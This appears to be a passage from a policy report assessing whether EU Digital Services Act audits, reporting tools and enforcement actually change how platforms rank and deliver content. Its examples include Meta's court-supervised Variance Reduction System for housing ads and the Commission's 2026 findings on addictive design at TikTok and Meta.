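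Independent researchers have measured more common problems. In 2025, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback published *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe on Very Large Online Platforms*, which covered France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its partners searched for keywords on contested subjects such as health and migration, sampled the results in proportion to their views, and had fact-checkers label them. Misleading content made up about 20% of the sample on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and on YouTube, and 2% on LinkedIn. The samples included only posts on contested subjects, so misleading content must make up a much smaller share of all views. Repeating the measurement in the same way could show whether a platform was improving. Linking an improvement to a reporting button would still require a comparison, such as a country where the button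 had not changed.

The 10% to 22% that Jamie and colleagues found describes what TikTok showed test accounts that had begun by searching for depression. Few users resemble those accounts, so the figures don't measure prevalence across the platform. No independent study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured prevalence before and after a platform changed its reporting tools.

Regulators have begun to count views themselves. On 3 December 2026, three days after accepting Meta's promises on reporting, the Commission accused the company of failing to protect people from scam advertisements. Millions of these had produced billions of impressions in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta had identified the risk, but it had stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments. Impressions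 measure exposure, which a count of deleted advertisements doesn't, but the announcement doesn't give the total number of advertisements Europeans saw, so the share that were scams is unknown. The Commission's suggested remedies include an easier way to report scams in bulk and checks on who is paying for an advertisement. The checks would work even if no user reported anything.

### What reporting buttons do well

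When someone posts a person's intimate photographs without consent, that person needs the platform to remove the post quickly, however common such posts are. Software may not recognise the post as illegal, because that depends on consent. Software may also miss defamation, impersonation and threats that only the target would understand. A reporting tool that helped all these people would be a success even if platform-wide figures did not change. It should be judged by how often valid reports lead to removal, and how quickly.

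Reports also leave a record. If Meta rejects a report, the person who filed it can appeal, and the new text box and attachments will let them add what the first reviewer did not know. Someone whose post Meta removed can appeal through the same process. A regulator can check a sample of these decisions, as Ireland's did when it passed users' complaints to the Commission. When a user rejects a video on TikTok, there is nothing for anyone else to examine.

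User reports could affect what circulates by improving automated detection. When reviewers confirm a report, the post becomes a labelled example for training a classifier to find similar posts. This is most valuable for new kinds of harm that older software was not trained to detect, such as scam advertisements with an AI-generated celebrity. A few thousand good reports could help remove many more posts that nobody reported, which the platform would count as proactive detections. The 96% to 99% figures may therefore understate what users contribute, and no published figure shows by how much.

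Reports are a biased sample. Andres and Slivko note that people rarely report what they agree with, so a classifier trained mainly on reports will learn less about posts that circulate among sympathisers than about posts that reach hostile or distressed readers. Organised groups can also report opponents in bulk. A platform can correct for both problems by having reviewers label random posts as well, and it could use those labels to measure prevalence.

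## What do auditors check, and what do platforms change afterwards?

Every year, very large platforms must let an outside firm check whether their reporting tools, feeds not based on profiling, and other DSA controls exist and work. If the firm finds fault, the platform must publish what it will do about it. Google's and Meta's published responses consist almost entirely of changes to wording, procedures and paperwork.

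### How an audit runs

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Under Article 37, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the year before the audit. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't serve for more than ten years in a row. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to John Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, published by the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. An audit takes a lot of work on both sides. For Meta's first one, a team of more than 40 people at the company spent over 20,000 hours producing documents and answering the auditor's questions.

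Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods available under the standard: auditors can inspect documents, settings and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, confirm facts with third parties, and repeat procedures themselves. These methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a ranking model that keeps retraining on new data may not keep behaving the same way.

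For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied but the auditor recommends an improvement. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the service negative. Unless every conclusion is positive, the auditor recommends measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report, which it must later publish. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

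According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), its auditor, EY, failed a service on an obligation if the relevant control worked for less than 95% of the year or if more than 5% of cases contained an error. EY could also fail a service for a serious fault that these percentages missed. At Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping, EY tested 30 decisions on reports of illegal content. Two of the replies (6.7%) did not tell people how to challenge the decision, so all three services received a negative conclusion.

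A sample of 30 is too small to apply a 5% limit reliably, because a service passes with one error and fails with two. A service that made this mistake in 10% of cases would still pass about 18% of the time, and one that made it in only 2% of cases would fail about 12% of the time. More importantly for users, the 5% limit applies to days and cases, and doesn't restrict how many views illegal content may receive.

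### Nearly everyone fails overall

In 2024, 18 of the 19 audited services, all except Wikipedia, received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 84%, or 16 services, received a negative overall opinion that year. The other two services with negative conclusions probably received no overall opinion.

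Of the 23 services that published audits in 2025, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because the Commission was investigating so many of the obligations concerned.

These opinions are a poor guide to how well a service complies. Google's five services passed 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, but all five failed overall. Each service had about 70 obligations. If each obligation had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, only about 1% of services would pass overall. Even with a 1% chance, about half would fail. These calculations support Google's complaint that the all-or-nothing rule gives an inaccurate picture.

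The conclusions on single obligations are more informative.

| Obligation | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what was decided on their report, and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Handle reports promptly and carefully | 36% | 14% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise | 0% | 23% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
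| Offer a non-profiled feed | 22% | 0% |
| All obligations | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes the overall trend as steady improvement. KPMG is an audit firm whose clients include TikTok, and it publishes *Compact*, so both tallies come from a company with an interest in the audits' reputation. Anyone can check the counts against the public reports, but the trend could also reflect auditors becoming more lenient or platforms learning what auditors want to see. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because its auditor gave a single opinion on each article of the law, which KPMG then counted once for every obligation in that article.

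The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed those available on 1 December, when some were still missing. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

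Scott and Jahangir caution that these documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for instance, reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear what share of all AI-generated videos that was. The audit system will soon cover more kinds of service. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

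### How auditors tested the feeds

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. They focused on obligations that depend on how an algorithm behaves.

| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
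| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's way of determining age unexamined |
| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that contracts make the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

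Of these auditors, only YouTube's reported that changing the options changed the recommendations. The published report does not include the size of the change, so a setting that altered one recommendation in a hundred might pass the audit as easily as one that altered most of them. The auditors established neither p nor e in the earlier formula, where p is the share of users who choose the option and e is its effect on them.

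The advertising tests have a similar gap. A keyword filter can stop an advertiser from asking to reach people with a particular illness, but the delivery system might still find them through the videos they watch. None of the tests in the table would detect this.

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently. The comparison also suggests that a platform can fail an audit because its auditor is candid. KPMG admitted that it could not tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube passed based on claims without published statistics.

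Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also favour auditing with automated accounts that behave like users, but they still consider conventional audits essential for areas such as security, moderation policies and governance, which these accounts cannot assess.

*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found similar differences at other platforms. Pinterest's auditor read code and documentation to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the recommender's main parameters. At X, FTI lacked the resources to carry out the tests it had planned.

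Auditors often judged a control against the platform's own standard. Under Article 27, the setting for changing the feed must be "directly and easily accessible". Snap, the company behind Snapchat, took this to mean that the tools were available to all users. Pinterest's definition required a pop-up and a single click, and TikTok blacked out its definition. A platform with a less demanding definition can therefore pass more easily.

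The lawyer Daniel Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation by the auditor. He thinks this is why EY did not object when Facebook and Instagram kept resetting users to the personalised feed. EY had checked that an alternative feed existed, but had not set out what an effective choice would require. The Amsterdam court later decided that question against Meta.

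In its report on YouTube, EY also says it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, because the law requires auditors to have the expertise to examine algorithms and gives them access to the data. The firms' caution is understandable, since nobody can guarantee how a constantly changing model will behave, but it means that a positive opinion is not a statement about the optimizer.

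### X changes its auditor

Auditors have often declined to reach a conclusion where the Commission was already investigating. In its first audit of Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 obligations, including those on reporting illegal content, manipulative design, protecting minors and reducing systemic risks. EY explained that the Commission might hold contrary evidence. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. The European Contact Group, which represents large audit firms, recommended declining in such cases, but Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA.

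In its first audit of X, FTI examined how X managed systemic risks and reached negative conclusions, even though the Commission was investigating the same subject. It was the only auditor to do so in that round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data-related risks separately, but it could not produce that assessment.

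FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy as a way of reducing risk, but FTI wanted X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk. To answer that, X would have had to examine how its ranking and moderation worked together.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might eventually interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. In 2025, X had no negative conclusions on individual obligations, although BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. X's better results on systemic risk followed a change of auditor and BDO's decision not to reach conclusions, so they are not evidence that X was managing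 those risks better.

A platform that dislikes its auditor's findings can reject them, hire another firm and leave the regulator to settle the matter years later. But changing auditors is not suspicious in itself. Some EU audit rules require it to protect independence, and AliExpress also changed its auditor that year. X may have been right that the law was unclear.

The Commission has since reached preliminary findings on matters where auditors had found no fault or reached no conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law*, the Commission preliminarily found in March 2026 that Stripchat and three other pornography sites let minors in after a single click confirming they were over 18. Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit the year before. Its auditor may have applied a weaker standard, since the guidelines rejecting self-declared age were not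 published until July 2025. In April 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, a subject on which EY had given no conclusion.

### From finding to remedy at Google

In its 2025 audit of Google Maps, EY checked whether Google stated the main parameters of its recommender system, as Article 27 requires. Google's terms described one factor behind the Maps community feed as "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities". EY accepted that the list of factors was complete, but recommended that Google name "recency" explicitly. Google promised to review the text and amend it by the end of 2025.

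This is a very small interface change. Readers of the page can now learn that a post's age affects its ranking. But the feed already weighted recency before the audit and presumably weights it the same way now, so users see the same posts in the same order.

The other remedies in Google's report are similar. The table sorts them by the four levels of change described at the start, with two extra labels for remedies that change only what staff do or what the company writes down.

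| What EY found | Google's response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Maps did not name "recency" as a ranking factor | Amend the text | Interface |
| Some terms lacked a summary or translations | Publish the summary, add a missing translation and review others | Interface |
| Some Android users of Google Play could not report illegal e-books in the app | Switch the option back on | Interface |
| YouTube's menu for reporting channels did not work for some people without a channel | Consider whether a change is needed | Interface, undecided |
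| Some replies to reports left out how to challenge the decision | New guidance and better quality checks | Staff procedure |
| Some reports from trusted flaggers waited too long | Repair the priority system and update guidance | Staff procedure |
| Documents did not fully explain risk scores or track mitigation measures | Expand the explanations, update templates and consider better tracking | Paperwork |
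| Transparency reports needed figures by language | Consider what to add | Paperwork |

None of these remedies changes a default, a filter or an objective. The fix to how platforms handle trusted flaggers' reports comes closest, because platforms that decide faster can remove illegal content sooner. But EY's finding concerned only one report out of four at Maps, Play and Shopping, and three out of ten at YouTube.

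Auditors do find real faults, such as the missing reporting option in Google Play. Google had switched it off by accident, and some users went without it from January to the end of May 2025. EY still concluded that Google Play complied, because people could report the same books through other apps or a web form. The fault therefore carried less weight than two incomplete letters out of 30.

Under Article 35, which requires measures against systemic risks to be "effective", EY asked Google to document its risk scores well enough for an auditor to repeat the scoring, and to track when it introduced each measure. EY did not recommend measuring whether harm had fallen. Under the related duty to assess risks, EY also asked Google to word three risk statements more clearly, and Google responded by restoring the wording it had used in 2023.

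Google's report leaves out 16 findings that the company fully resolved before the audit ended, and some of those may have led to deeper changes. Google also changes its products for reasons unrelated to audits. But Meta's first audit led to similar remedies. Meta added an option to Facebook Dating to turn off recommendations based on the user's activity, and explained in its advertising library why it had taken certain ads down. It was still working on three faults in its transparency reports.

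Auditors can challenge a platform's design. In 2025, one auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. KPMG reports the case but does not name the platform or say whether it removed either feature.

### Controls that drift away from practice

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many rules and offices because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. They thought that following every rule closely would disrupt the work, so organisations keep the rules separate from it and avoid inspecting themselves closely.

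Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to spread as outsiders monitored organisations more closely, because monitoring makes a rule harder to ignore without making it more useful.

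DSA audits are reasonably good at finding policy-practice decoupling, such as a reporting option that a company has switched off, but much worse at finding means-ends decoupling. TikTok's daily reminder would probably pass a compliance audit, although it barely reduced teenagers' use. In such a case, the auditor can do its job properly and the compliance team can carry out every recommendation without any change in how others at the company tune the feed.

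Decoupling theory cannot show that a particular control is useless, because that requires measuring outcomes. The gap between formal rules and daily practice can also close again. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had long been able to ignore. This changed the teachers' daily work and caused considerable turmoil.

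### Facebook's earlier privacy assessments

Facebook had already been assessed under a similar system in the United States. In 2011 it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent firm assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

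PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance. In December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people had installed the developer's personality quiz, but Facebook also let the app collect data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The public version of PwC's assessment does not mention any of this.

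Facebook may well have had the required controls, as PwC found, but the data left through a channel that Facebook had deliberately built for developers, so having a privacy programme did not prove that the data was safe. Megan Gray, a lawyer, pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that these assessments could rest largely on what a company's managers told the assessor.

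In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order requiring Facebook's assessor to do its own sampling and testing and not to rely mainly on management's word. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. The DSA gives the Commission no comparable control over a platform's choice of auditor, which is why X could replace FTI with BDO.

### Do the first audits lay the groundwork?

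Defenders of DSA audits can reply that it is too early to judge the audits by their effect on feeds. A regulator cannot enforce rules against a company that keeps no records, has not defined its terms and has put nobody in charge. On this view, the first rounds of audits create the documents and controls that later enforcement needs.

Audits have made platforms disclose internal standards that outsiders can now criticise. Holznagel learned from the audits that Facebook defines a "timely" decision on an appeal as one made within 72 hours. Facebook counted seven violations in a year as posting illegal content "frequently", and then blocked the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. Platforms also fix faults that auditors find. Google's 2025 audit lists nine negative findings from the first year that the company had since fully remedied.

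Procedural duties can also affect a product. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. In 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite Rewards without this assessment. The programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU. More recently, the Commission drew on Meta's own risk assessments in its case over scam advertisements.

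But in these two cases the Commission relied on the duty to assess risks, and neither case shows that the yearly audit made a difference. In November 2026 Meta promised a two-click reporting process. This also came from a Commission investigation, on a subject where EY had reached no conclusion. LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people based on sensitive data after the Commission asked it for information. KPMG counted 58 such requests to platforms by early 2026, 15 of which had led to investigations. Albert accepts that audits give outsiders some view of how platforms comply, but doubts that they currently add much on systemic risks.

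Auditors could ask for better evidence under the existing rules. The Commission's regulation on DSA audits requires them to analyse whether measures against systemic risks are effective, and the DSA gives them access to all relevant data. An auditor who asked TikTok for its before-and-after figures on the daily reminder could have reported how little the reminder changed.

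## Has regulation ever changed the ranking or delivery system itself?

Regulators have forced a change to a delivery system at least once. A settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta, from the start of 2023, to adjust how its advertising system chose who saw housing ads. Meta had earlier tried to solve the same problem by removing options from advertisers' menu, so the case allows a comparison between changing the interface and changing delivery.

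### The options Facebook removed in 2019

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing and housing advertisements by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and others sued Facebook in March 2018 and settled a year later. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender and some kinds of location.

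It also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, such as its customers, and finds other users who resemble them. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields when matching users.

But an advertiser's targeting only determines who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook then chooses which ad to show each user through an auction, whose result depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed that this stage can skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser's targeting does not. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads and compared ads with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85%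 women, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, compared with about 51% for others.

Part of the skew came from prices. Women cost more to reach, so the audience for ads with very low budgets was over 55% men, while the audience for the same ads with high budgets was under 45% men. Facebook's predictions also contributed to the skew. Ali and colleagues made some pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square, and delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Facebook's software had apparently classified the image and predicted who would like it before any user could react.

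Ali and colleagues ran these tests before the new restrictions took effect, so their results show why the restrictions might fail but not whether they did. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested the replacement tool directly in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known mix of men and women, used the old and new tools to create an audience from each list, and ran the same ad to both audiences. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who received the ad through the old tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the new one. Removing the inputs had eliminated about a tenth of the skew from an even split (4.9 of 46.1 percentage points). The results for age were similar. Those for race pointed the same way but were less certain, because Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an ad reaches.

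Ad delivery added further skew. When Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised two kinds of job to the same new-style audience, balanced by age and gender, the ad for artificial intelligence jobs went mostly to young men and the ad for supermarket jobs mostly to middle-aged women. A model that can't use someone's gender can still use hundreds of other facts that correlate with it, such as the pages they like. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or of building the tool badly.

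Meta (2023) later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups, even without the targeting options it had removed.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) kept the 2019 limits on targeting, ended the use of Special Ad Audiences for housing, and required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct ad delivery. If the two sides could not agree on numerical targets by mid-December 2022, the agreement would lapse at the end of the year and, according to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the government would go ahead with the lawsuit.

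Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Facebook, told ProPublica that earlier negotiations had failed to hold the company accountable for algorithmic bias. He considered this "a question of will", not feasibility.

VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. In outline, it works as follows.

1. Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. It weights them by how many ads they saw, and works out each group's share of the total.
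2. Once the ad is running, Meta counts what share of its impressions each group has received. (An impression is one showing of an ad.) It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, using only totals with some random noise added for privacy.
3. It calculates the gap between the two sets of shares.
4. If a group is getting too few impressions, VRS raises the ad's bid for users whom it predicts will narrow the gap. It lowers the bid for users who would widen it, and then measures again.

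The settlement calls the gap "variance", although it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience's impressions − group's share of this ad's impressions|

A hypothetical ad has an eligible audience that is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but those groups receive 72%, 8%, 12% and 8% of its impressions. The differences are 12, 7, 3 and 2 percentage points. Half their sum is 12, so 12% of impressions would have to move to other groups for the two distributions to match.

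The bid matters because of how Meta picks the winner of an auction:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

In an invented example, a housing ad with a bid of 4, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.01 scores 0.09 and loses to a rival that scores 0.10. If VRS raises the bid from 4 to 5, the housing ad scores 0.11 and wins, although its estimated chance of a response has not changed. VRS therefore corrects the results of Meta's prediction model without changing the model, much as demotion does in a feed. A machine-learning module chooses whether to adjust the bid up or down. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers trained the module by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The module receives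 a numerical summary of the user but no label for the user's race or sex.

The 2019 fix failed because the model could rebuild the missing information from other data. VRS measures who saw the ad and keeps correcting delivery, so it can counter a skew whatever the cause. However, it corrects only the skew that Meta's delivery introduces. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience is mostly white, so VRS will steer delivery toward a mostly white audience.

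### The targets and Meta's results

The US Department of Justice and Meta agreed on targets in January 2023. Meta had to meet them in stages, under court supervision until 27 June 2026, according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Each target sets the share of housing ads whose variance must stay below a limit. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives the results for May to August 2024.

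| Group | Variance at most | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target by 3.4 to 8 percentage points. For about one in seven of the larger ads, the racial makeup of the people shown the ad still differed from that of the eligible audience by more than 10%, which the agreement allowed.

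The 10% variance limit is also more lenient than it sounds. If the invented ad above went 70% to white users and 5% to Black users, with the other groups unchanged, its variance would be exactly 10% and it would pass. Black users would have received a third of the impressions expected from their share of the audience. This ad would exceed the 5% limit, but the agreement allowed up to 39% of the larger ads to do so.

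Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Every four months Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied, and in this round its results matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the method's sensitivity with artificial data and found that the share of ads that passed depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Guidehouse nonetheless considered Meta's 50% threshold standard practice. It could not examine the individual user records behind the totals, so its check would reveal errors in Meta's arithmetic but probably not in the counts.

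### What happened when outsiders bought ads

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. VRS switches on when an advertiser labels an ad as a housing ad. Leaving the label off a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules, so the researchers used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services instead. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label and once without. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. They repeated the comparison with different audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

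VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race to below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so VRS had less to correct. The ads aren't representative of ordinary housing ads, because the researchers picked several for their likely skew.

Only Meta knows the exact shares that VRS aims for, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery of the ads that had VRS switched on. Because ads tend to be close to their own average, this baseline could understate their skew. As a check, the researchers also estimated the baseline from the number of people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts. This gave 43% Black users, compared with 42% from the averaging. A one-point error is too small to explain the fall in skew.

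With VRS on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six pairs, both groups compared saw less of the hair-product ad. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses while the other gains nothing. The settlement did not forbid levelling down. Its targets count impressions rather than people, so, as Imana and colleagues point out, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

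A test of an alternative to VRS suggests that the loss was avoidable. The researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared their total reach with that of one $20 campaign under VRS. The split budget reached more people in every group in the vast majority of comparisons. Advertisers rarely know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes.

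The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, however many impressions it received. In a sample of 32,867 political ads on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads followed the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving more than three-quarters of impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that it did so. The reviewer could have ruled it out by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

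Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads provides the best evidence that the targets mattered. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label, to an audience whose baseline was about 42% Black.

| Label on the ad | Binding target? | Share of audience that was Black |
|---|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | No | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | No | 55–60% |
| Housing | Yes | 43–44% |

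Nearly all of the skew disappeared under the housing label, but most of it remained under the other two. The test used one ad with three repetitions, and Meta may have had technical reasons for using different settings. But the company and the ad were the same, and Meta says all three labels use the same framework. The most obvious difference is that an outside reviewer checked housing ads against a numerical standard.

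Nobody seems to have measured whether VRS changed who rents or buys homes, which is what the Fair Housing Act is ultimately about.

### Did the system outlast the settlement?

The court's supervision ended in June 2026, and Meta does not appear to have announced whether VRS is still running. Meta welcomed the first successful verification in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) and promised to keep improving the technology. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists only five reports from the reviewer, the last issued in October 2024 and updated that December. A report was due every four months, so there should have been about ten by the time supervision ended. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so later reports may exist.

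The interface change was still in place in late November 2026, when Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* advertising policy required anyone placing housing, job or financial ads in the United States to declare them and use approved targeting options. The policy does not mention VRS. Advertisers would notice at once if the old targeting options came back, but they probably wouldn't notice if Meta switched off VRS, since Meta has never told them how it adjusts their bids.

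Researchers could find out by repeating the paired test. At $20 an ad, 36 pairs cost $1,440.

### TikTok gives up a rewards programme

The European Commission had one quick success with TikTok Lite Rewards, which TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024 without a risk assessment. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for gift vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok paused it two days later. TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that got round the withdrawal. The Commission made that promise binding on 5 August.

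The remedy affected every user of the programme, regardless of their settings, and anyone could check whether the rewards had gone. It also barred TikTok from relaunching the scheme under a new name, the obvious way to adapt. But the programme was only weeks old and ran in two countries, so TikTok gave up little existing business. The feed's ranking stayed the same, and no published figures show how much extra viewing the rewards had caused.

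### The Commission's findings of 2026

In 2026 the Commission turned to features that platforms depend on far more. It issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design in February, on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram in July, and on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's main feed in November.

In its February findings, the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and the company's own test of its daily reminder supports this view. The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already records these outcomes, and a regulator could ask for them before and after a change.

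The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as its concerns. It concludes that Meta did not adequately assess the risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and that its existing safety measures "failed to effectively tackle" them. The Commission has now judged both companies' tools by whether they work, which the yearly audits mostly did not assess.

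In November the European Commission said that rabbit holes on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image can do harm. It considers the repetition itself harmful, especially to minors and vulnerable adults. A single sad video may be harmless and legal, so removing illegal posts faster would not solve this problem.

The remedies under discussion in the three cases include turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, ranking posts less by engagement, and relying less on viewing time as a sign of what people want. Some evidence suggests that changing the defaults could reduce use. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), found that people watched less after switching autoplay off. But Netflix viewers choose a series and then decide after each episode whether to continue, while TikTok users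 who have to swipe for the next video already do so hundreds of times a day, so infinite scroll probably matters more on TikTok.

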